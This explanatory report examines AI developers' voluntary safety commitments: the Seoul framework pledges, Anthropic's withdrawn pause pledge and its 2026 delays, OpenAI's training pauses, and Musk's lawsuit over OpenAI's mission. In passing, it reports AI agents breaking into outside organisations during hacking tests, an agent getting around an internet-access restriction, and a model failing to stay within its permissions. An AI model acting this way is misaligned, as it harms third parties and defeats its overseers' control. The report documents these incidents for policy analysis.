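At the AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let outsiders test their models before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico found in April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access.

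On 21 May 2024, at the next summit, in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the more specific Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies agreed to them. Many had also signed the White House pledges, but the newcomers included xAI, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

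*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, copy in AGORA) committed each company to publish a safety framework by the following summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how the company would keep its models below them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. The companies also "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below the threshold.

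That last promise is far stronger than anything in the White House document, but the company controls nearly every step that leads to it. The company sets the thresholds, with some outside advice, and assesses whether its own safeguards are good enough, so it doesn't have to stop unless it finds an intolerable risk itself. The text includes the principle that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it doesn't assign that job to anyone outside the company.

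The promise to publish a framework by a set date is easier to check, since anyone can look for the framework on the company's website. The companies also reaffirmed most of the White House commitments, including red-teaming, protection of model weights and public reporting. For xAI and Mistral, these were promises they had not made in 2023.

### Who published a framework

Companies had until 10 February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so they mostly had to keep existing documents up to date. Others published theirs in the last days before the deadline.

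METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has kept a list of the companies' published safety frameworks. By March 2025, four more companies had joined the original 16, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks. Two copies of the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* show what changed afterwards. In the earlier copy, xAI had published only a draft, and Nvidia, one of the four companies that joined later, had published nothing. In the later copy, both had finished frameworks, and the status of the 20 companies was as follows.

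| | Original 16 | Four that joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published nothing | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, Minimax |

IBM had summarised its existing practices but set out no framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on devices. So ten of the original 16 companies eventually kept their promise, at least in the most basic sense. That is more than one might expect when there was no penalty for breaking it, though companies risked some embarrassment because a missing framework was easy to spot.

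The promise involved more than publishing a document. The Midas Project (2025), a group that campaigns for companies to keep their safety promises, judged that most signatories had not delivered every component. These included Meta, which had published a framework, and Mistral, which had not. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve frameworks and found many of the commitments too vague to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median, so the median was about 18 per cent.

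Critics also noticed that some companies' frameworks let them relax their safeguards if rivals took less care. The Seoul pledge those companies had made to governments and the public in May 2024 has no such condition.

### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google published its framework in good time but drew the best-known complaint under the Seoul commitments. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, without a model card. A model card is the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release, and a fuller one later that month.

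In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They objected that Google had published the model's documentation late and disclosed too little about outside testing. Google told Time magazine that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It said outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), had examined the model.

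The disagreement is over two passages in the Seoul text. In one, the companies commit to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations. In the other, they commit to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks. Neither passage has a deadline, so Google could publish a card three weeks late, or name an outside tester five months late, and still claim to have kept its promise.

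The parliamentarians had the stronger argument about the promise's purpose, because people need to know a model's limits when they start using it, and the public was already using this one. Google had also signed the White House pledge to report on "all new significant model public releases", and calling a release experimental does not seem to make it any less public. But the White House text has no deadline either, so Google probably complied with the wording of both documents while defeating much of their purpose. Adding one phrase, such as "on or before the day of release", would have settled the matter.

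Outsiders could see that the model card was missing, but it was much harder for them to judge whether Google had tested the model properly before March, because the evidence was inside the company. Even if the parliamentarians were right on every point, the commitments gave no one the authority to rule on their complaint, order Google to publish sooner next time or impose a fine. The letter brought Google some bad press, and the company had to answer it publicly.

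### What remains of the pledges in late 2026

The White House pledges lost their sponsor when the Biden administration left office. After the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep the pledges. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements about working with government or developing AI responsibly. FedScoop's article has no reply from the other seven.

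Congress has not passed a law on substantially the same issues, so the pledges are arguably still in effect by their own terms. In practice, they have become historical documents, and the Trump administration has since collected its own promises in the White House Accord. Companies may well still be doing the work they pledged. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals told FedScoop that companies were unlikely to stop investing in many of the areas the pledges covered.

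The Seoul commitments have had a more lasting effect than the White House pledges, because they produced frameworks that laws such as California's SB 53 could build on. But the promise to hold back a dangerous model has weakened. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July on a review for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI. Seven outside reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models approached specified danger thresholds. The institute has long called for aggressive action, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, so their grades for the companies (the best was a C+, for Anthropic) may be harsh. The finding about the commitments depends much less on the reviewers' opinions,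 because it concerns changes to published wording.

All four companies had agreed in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. A company that weakens its pause commitment can still argue that it has kept this promise, the strongest it made in Seoul, because the text allows companies' approaches to "evolve" as long as they tell the public about the change and give their reasons. This allowance applies to every numbered paragraph, including the one with the promise not to deploy.

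## Anthropic's pledge to pause, its withdrawal and the pauses of 2026

In September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any AI company. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic promised that if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place before its models needed them, it would pause development and deployment until it could. The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), describes this as "a public commitment" that Anthropic will neither train nor release a model that could do catastrophic damage unless it has measures to keep the risk acceptable. The same sentence appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025).

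Anthropic made this promise to the public, so nobody had a contract to enforce. But the promise was more definite than most. If Anthropic trained a model without safeguards that its policy required, it would clearly have broken its word, and some of its staff would know.

### How the exception grew

The pledge had an exception from the start. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace how it changed. Both work at GovAI, an AI governance research institute, but wrote on their own behalf.

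In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. The second version, from October 2024, no longer required an emergency. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

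The later exception made the pledge much weaker because a merely careless rival could trigger it, which was not true of the 2023 exception. In a close race, there will probably be a careless rival sooner or later. So the pledge already depended on competitors' behavior sixteen months before Anthropic dropped it.

Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy too. Anthropic (2026) admits on its page of policy updates that during the first year it finished one round of tests three days late, left basic techniques out of some tests, and did not design the tests in one domain to show the safety margin the policy called for. It judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and made the testing rules less specific. Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting these lapses, which outsiders would have struggled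 to find, but it also judged its own breaches and rewrote the rules itself.

### The case for dropping the pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and no longer contained the pledge. In it, Anthropic argued that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

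Anthropic fears that a lab pausing alone would make the world less safe. This can only happen if the rivals that gain from the pause are considerably more dangerous than the lab that pauses, or if the safety research it gives up is very valuable. In Gan's racing model, where all labs are equally careful, restraint by a single lab lowers the risk. Anthropic may well be more careful than some of its competitors, but it is not a neutral judge of that.

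Another argument is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could mean very expensive safeguards or a pause. There is some evidence that the thresholds were becoming awkward. One of them, AI R&D-4, applied to a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model with goals of its own and explaining how the company had reduced them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that this was getting harder to rule out and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold.

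Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, because it did not want to rely on that judgement alone, so the timing does not show that it was dodging the requirement. But the episode supports the argument that a company is a poor judge of whether it has crossed a threshold when crossing it would seriously hurt its business.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a blog post. According to Williams and Freund, he acknowledged that moving away from an implied promise to pause was the biggest change. He stressed how much effort Anthropic's existing protections had taken, and argued that the strictest security standards are not currently possible. His example was Level 5 on the scale that RAND, a research organisation, uses to grade the security of model weights. Level 4 would protect against theft by hostile states. He also thought that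 sufficient regulation was unlikely. If he is right about the security standards, a company that promised to pause until it met them would be promising to stop indefinitely while its rivals carried on.

### The case against

Critics objected that Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was binding. Williams and Freund agree that the company gave this impression, despite the exception in a footnote, and failed to correct it. Some critics also think the original commitment was stronger than Anthropic later suggested. Whether or not it was, critics have less reason to believe Anthropic's future promises.

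Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. An employee who turned down a better-paid job because of the pause pledge could claim that she relied on it, but she would find it hard to win in court. The pledge had an exception and Anthropic had revised the policy several times, so a judge could conclude that relying on the pledge was unreasonable. A regulator would also find it hard to win a case, because Anthropic dropped the pledge openly and gave its reasons.

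Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They think using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its own models added little to the danger, even if they added a lot. They prefer the open withdrawal because they think it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to retain a promise it won't fulfil.

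Williams and Freund still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Deploying without adequate safeguards under the old policy would have caused a scandal and possibly drawn in regulators. A pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously, and might have pushed governments to act. A long report in which the company calls the risk too high and then justifies going ahead will not have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would treat the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did weaken or drop theirs, according to the Future of Life Institute's review, but they were not necessarily following Anthropic.

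### What replaced the pledge

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans are fairly modest. Anthropic will keep at least its existing protections, such as automatic filters on dangerous requests, for models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. Its recommendations for the industry are more demanding and include security close to RAND's Level 4 for the most capable models. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations alone.

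It added two kinds of public document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security and safety research, some with target dates. Anthropic describes them as public goals and "not hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal method that could find ways around Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with the results of reward programmes run between April and September. That is useful evidence of progress, although Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had been met.

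Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that danger. The reports cover public models and some that only Anthropic's staff can use. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) devotes more than sixty pages to the danger of models acting against their developers' intentions. It works through eight claims, lists limitations and includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the assessment.

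The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, approve each report and decide what happens to the models. If the decision to go ahead depends heavily on comparing Anthropic's models with rivals' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, must also approve it. An outside reviewer must examine a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out too much for an outside researcher to judge the risk properly. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to ask for an outside review and has had to approve the reviewers. Another firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe.

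Anthropic has revised the new policy four times. The latest version appears to be 3.4 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), which took effect on 8 July. The company's policy page listed no later version in mid-November. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular security clearance could read the full Risk Reports. Version 3.4 guarantees the full text to only 200 employees, and the rest get a minimally redacted version. Anthropic had reasons to keep sensitive material within a smaller group, but the change means that fewer people can tell whether the public version is misleading.

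### The promises that depend on rivals

Only three commitments in the policy, all in Appendix A, can still require Anthropic to delay a model because of what it knows about its competitors.

| Situation | What triggers the commitment | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and to delay development and deployment as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
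| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell, and to delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement on its own, and could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

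Anthropic itself judges whether each of these conditions is met. It decides whether it has a lead, how good its competitors' safety measures are and whether a model counts as highly capable. Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to be sure and will have to use its best judgement.

Under the first commitment, the leader would spend its lead on safety. This is sensible, but the commitment lapses once Anthropic believes the lead has gone. The second needs strong evidence about all relevant competitors, so a single careless one can stop it from applying. Suppose three companies are level and one has poor safeguards. The first commitment does not apply because nobody has a clear lead, and the second does not apply because of the careless company. The third requires no delay. Anthropic gave this same situation as its reason for dropping the pledge, and it is probably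 the most dangerous one.

Version 3.1, from April, added that Anthropic might pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so. The company said this had always been true. The addition makes clear that the policy leaves Anthropic free to pause, but it gives no one grounds to complain if Anthropic doesn't.

### When is a model highly capable?

Under the policy, a highly capable model is one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated research and development. The threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI is progressing at twice its normal speed for reasons that probably include the automation of research.

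Twice the speed means fitting two years' progress into one. In Anthropic's example, developers would normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, for a ninefold gain. Two such years would give an 81-fold gain, so the speed of progress has doubled when one year's gain reaches about 81-fold. Anthropic must compare the current speed with both the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to research and the progress it would expect without that contribution. Progress must also look likely to accelerate further. Version 3.4 clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if it were far faster than people could have managed without AI.

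METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how much can depend on such a definition. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic's report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated from the unredacted version that the company's own figures implied 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. But the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such measurement.

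METR could see material that the public could not, but Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show rivals how to go faster. That danger is real, and it means that competition limits what outsiders can verify even when a company lets an evaluator in.

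Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its stock-market listing prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The disclosure was therefore addressed to investors, who have the strongest legal claim to accuracy because they can sue over false statements in a prospectus. Anthropic said it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold.

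It is unclear what this means for Appendix A. Its commitments apply if Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, but the company did not say which future models it had in mind or when it expected them. Even if such a model is imminent, Anthropic would also need clear evidence that OpenAI and others will not soon have one, or strong evidence that they have all contained the risk. The company said it was still evaluating the implications.

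### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers also wrote exceptions into their frameworks in case rivals don't adopt similar safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with high or critical capabilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) is looser. It presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and Google's adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

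OpenAI must announce the change, which gives outsiders something to check. Its test of overall risk is less reassuring, because once one dangerous model is on the market, a company can nearly always argue that a second adds little risk. Williams and Freund saw the same temptation in Anthropic's old exception. The rules may soon change, since Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite them after its models attacked another company.

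Anthropic's old exception and OpenAI's clause both start from strong safeguards and let the company weaken them if a rival is careless. Appendix A instead starts from Anthropic's own plans and adds duties if its rivals are careful or far behind. If the company has too little evidence about its rivals, the stronger safeguards therefore stay in place under the old exception and OpenAI's clause, but are not required under Appendix A.

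### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The two-week pause covered training to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI did not restart its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers.

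At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributed the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI paused all other training and testing of its most capable models that involved tools, as well as their operational use with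 tools. In the announcement these agencies reported, it set no end date and said only that it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. This is better evidence of restraint than the training pauses, because OpenAI gave up a planned product over a result that outsiders might never have discovered. But the decision came within days of one incident and while a US senator was investigating an earlier one, so a release would have been unusually risky for the company as well as for the public.

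Anthropic's next delay is the hardest to explain as a reaction to an incident. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company was taking steps to slow down, including moving the start of pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January 2027. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes him as saying that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. Anthropic had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. It used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

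Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and related work. The pretraining delay would last at least six weeks, or longer if Anthropic was dissatisfied with its progress in January. The delay resembles the pause Anthropic had promised in 2023, except that the company now decided both when to pause and what standard to meet before resuming.

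Even without an incident, Anthropic was under scrutiny. It had just listed on the stock market, METR had reported that its development was going about twice as fast as before, and the company had declared its own threshold met. Amodei had also publicly committed himself to going slower in September, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. Starting the next model on schedule would have been embarrassing. Still, nothing in the published policy clearly required Anthropic to wait, and a developer that cared only about speed would probably have gone ahead.

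So companies do sometimes hold back without a binding pledge, most often after something has gone wrong. Where a pause had a known end, the company resumed within weeks, after judging for itself that it was safe. Fixing a system that lets agents escape is in a developer's interest, since the next victim may sue. These pauses are therefore weak evidence of whether a company would stop for months over a danger that mostly threatened other people while its rivals kept going, which is the case the 2023 pledge was meant for.

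Alongside the delay, Anthropic introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research to make future models more capable. Amodei thinks the law should require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds two weeks hopelessly inadequate. He assumes six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total only 12 weeks. But the rule is short, definite and unconditional, and an evaluator with access to Anthropic's records could check it. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment, so it can end it at any time.

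Amodei still regards a general pause in AI development as neither feasible nor desirable, but he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain why Anthropic would realise this in time, or why it would then stop. To show that Anthropic had broken the new commitment, someone would have to prove what its leaders believed, whereas the old pledge at least tied a pause to safeguards that other people could read about.

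## OpenAI's founding mission in court and before the attorneys general

OpenAI began as a charity and wrote part of its mission into the charity's legal documents, which made that part more likely to be enforceable in court than a pledge like Anthropic's. Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued to enforce the mission and lost in May 2026. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had already achieved more by negotiating with OpenAI before it restructured in October 2025.

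### What OpenAI promised

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 federal court ruling published on FindLaw, sets out the founding terms. OpenAI would fund and carry out AI research, produce technology that benefits the public, seek to make that technology open source, and not be organised for private gain. The founders also agreed that safety should be "a first-class requirement". These aims are broad enough that a laboratory could claim to pursue them at almost any speed.

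In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI added a more specific promise to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

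If OpenAI kept this promise, it would leave the race at the most dangerous moment, but it would also give up its own chance of winning just as a rival was about to win. OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is close enough, careful enough and sufficiently aligned with its values, and as far as is publicly known, it has never decided that one was. An outsider would struggle to prove it wrong, because two well-informed people can easily disagree about whether a rival's chance of success is 40 per cent or 60.

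In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and promised to cap what its investors and employees could earn, with the rest going to the nonprofit. According to the order on FindLaw, those earnings had to pass $250 billion in total before the nonprofit received its share. Microsoft could earn up to $20 billion on the $1 billion it invested in 2019, and up to $60 billion on the $10 billion it promised in 2023. The second limit was to grow by 20 per cent a year from January 2025, which would take it past $120 billion by 2028. The cap was a term in agreements with investors, who had no reason to insist on limiting their own profits. OpenAI abandoned it in the 2025 restructuring and gave investors ordinary shares instead.

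In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this problem over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to the promised 20 per cent.

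Leike's public complaint makes that report more credible, but a breach would still be hard to prove. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, it had promised 20 units, or 5 a year if spread evenly. OpenAI never promised to spread them evenly, so it could have given the team very little at first and claimed that the rest would follow by July 2027. It could also have counted safety research done by other teams. Because the 20 per cent applied only to computing power OpenAI had already secured, safety research's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI bought more chips. Only OpenAI had the records needed to check any of this.

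The public could do nothing about it, and there is no known case of a researcher suing because she had relied on the promise.

### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

The state attorney general is mainly responsible for enforcing a charity's purpose, because a charity has no shareholders to sue its directors, and its beneficiaries may be too numerous or vaguely defined to do so. Courts have let a few other people sue, but they worry that letting anyone sue would expose charities to constant harassment.

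According to the order on FindLaw, California has widened the group of people who can sue over a charitable trust. In 1964 the state's Supreme Court let people with a "special interest" in a trust, such as its trustees, sue. In 2005 a California appeals court let a donor sue over a professorship it had funded at the University of California, Los Angeles, because the university had accepted the money but had not appointed anyone qualified. The *Restatement*, an influential summary of American trust law, used to exclude the person who set up the trust from those who may sue, but its 2012 edition includes them.

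Most donors still can't use this route. A gift to a charity's general purposes creates no trust, so someone who sends $100 to a hospital has nothing to enforce. A gift made specifically for medical research may create a trust. Employees who disagree with a charity's direction don't have a special interest merely because they work there. Twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief supporting Musk in April 2025, but they had no claims of their own in the case and could only offer the judge arguments.

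Members of the public are in the weakest position to enforce OpenAI's mission, even though the charity is meant to benefit all of humanity. Because the mission concerns everyone equally, no one has a special interest in it. They have to rely on an attorney general, who may have other priorities or disagree with them. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's case.

### Musk's lawsuit

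Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In September 2017, when the founders were discussing a for-profit arm, he told them he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman also sent reassurances. But in November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he did not want to say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose.)

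Musk's commitment to the nonprofit is open to question. He had proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had pushed for a for-profit entity himself and left when he failed to get control of it (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). He resigned from the board in February 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

Elon Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case, and sued again in federal court in August. He then asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to stop OpenAI's planned restructuring until a trial, and she refused in March 2025. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her as calling it "a toss-up" whether his donations had created a charitable trust. But she took the issue seriously enough to offer an early trial, and Fortune (2025) reported that she seemed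 inclined to block the change if a trust existed.

In January 2026 she let four claims against OpenAI go forward. Musk had to show the following.

| Claim | What it required | Why it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Musk gave the money for a specific charitable purpose, and OpenAI departed from it | The two sides disputed whether he had attached conditions to his gifts |
| Constructive fraud | OpenAI broke a duty of trust to him, and he lost by relying on it | It depended on the first claim |
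| Fraud | OpenAI's leaders knowingly misled him, and he reasonably relied on what they told him | Brockman's notes could support it, and Musk kept paying after the reassurances |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI unfairly kept a benefit it had received at his expense | The two sides disputed when he learned of the alleged wrong |

OpenAI had argued that Musk could not sue, partly because he had given the money through donor-advised funds, which are accounts from which a donor recommends gifts after giving up ownership of the money. The judge rejected this argument, holding that Musk could sue both as the alleged trust's creator and because he had a special interest in it. His claim that Microsoft had knowingly assisted the breach also survived. These rulings did not establish that Musk was right about the facts, because at this stage the judge had to view the evidence in the light most favourable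 to him.

Musk went to trial against OpenAI on two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He wanted the court to order the return of more than $130 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit arm, remove Altman and Brockman, and unwind the restructuring.

### How the case ended

After three weeks of testimony, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the resulting cut-off dates as August 2021 and August 2022. A claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, about the alleged wrong before its cut-off date.

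Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI pointed out that Altman had sent Musk draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in 2018 and a draft announcement in 2019, and that Musk had written publicly in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". That remark makes it hard to believe that he suspected nothing until 2023, although the court found no evidence that Altman had told him how high the profit cap was or how much the nonprofit had transferred to the subsidiary.

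The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form. The case therefore did not resolve whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, despite three weeks of testimony.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Can a major donor such as Musk sue to enforce a charitable trust? | Yes, according to the judge's ruling before trial |
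| Did he lose that right by giving through donor-advised funds? | No, according to the same ruling |
| Did he sue in time? | No, according to the jury and the judge |
| Did his gifts create a trust that required OpenAI to stay nonprofit and open source? | Undecided |
| Did OpenAI break its founding promises? | Undecided |

OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, insisted that the verdict was substantive, not technical. He has a point, because the jurors had to decide what Musk knew and when. But they did not decide whether OpenAI had kept its promises, so the verdict does not prove that it did.

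The evidence on that question was mixed. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that two law professors testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm, which had generated value for the nonprofit, about $200 billion by one estimate. Whether OpenAI betrayed its mission depends partly on whether one thinks the charity's purpose was to fund good works or to control the technology.

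Deadlines for suing are a particular problem when a company changes in stages. In 2019 OpenAI could say that its new subsidiary capped investors' returns and was under the nonprofit's control, so a lawsuit might have looked premature. By 2023 the change was much more obvious, but the jury found that Musk had sued too late. To avoid missing the deadline, a donor has to sue at the first sign of trouble, when the evidence is weakest and the charity may still change course.

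Even a victory for Musk might have done little for safety. He claimed to have donated on the condition that OpenAI stay nonprofit and open source. Neither condition would have required OpenAI to test a model or hold one back, and the open-source condition could do harm, since a company can't take back a dangerous model's weights after publishing them. The judge also ruled that the risk of AI destroying humanity was outside the scope of the trial.

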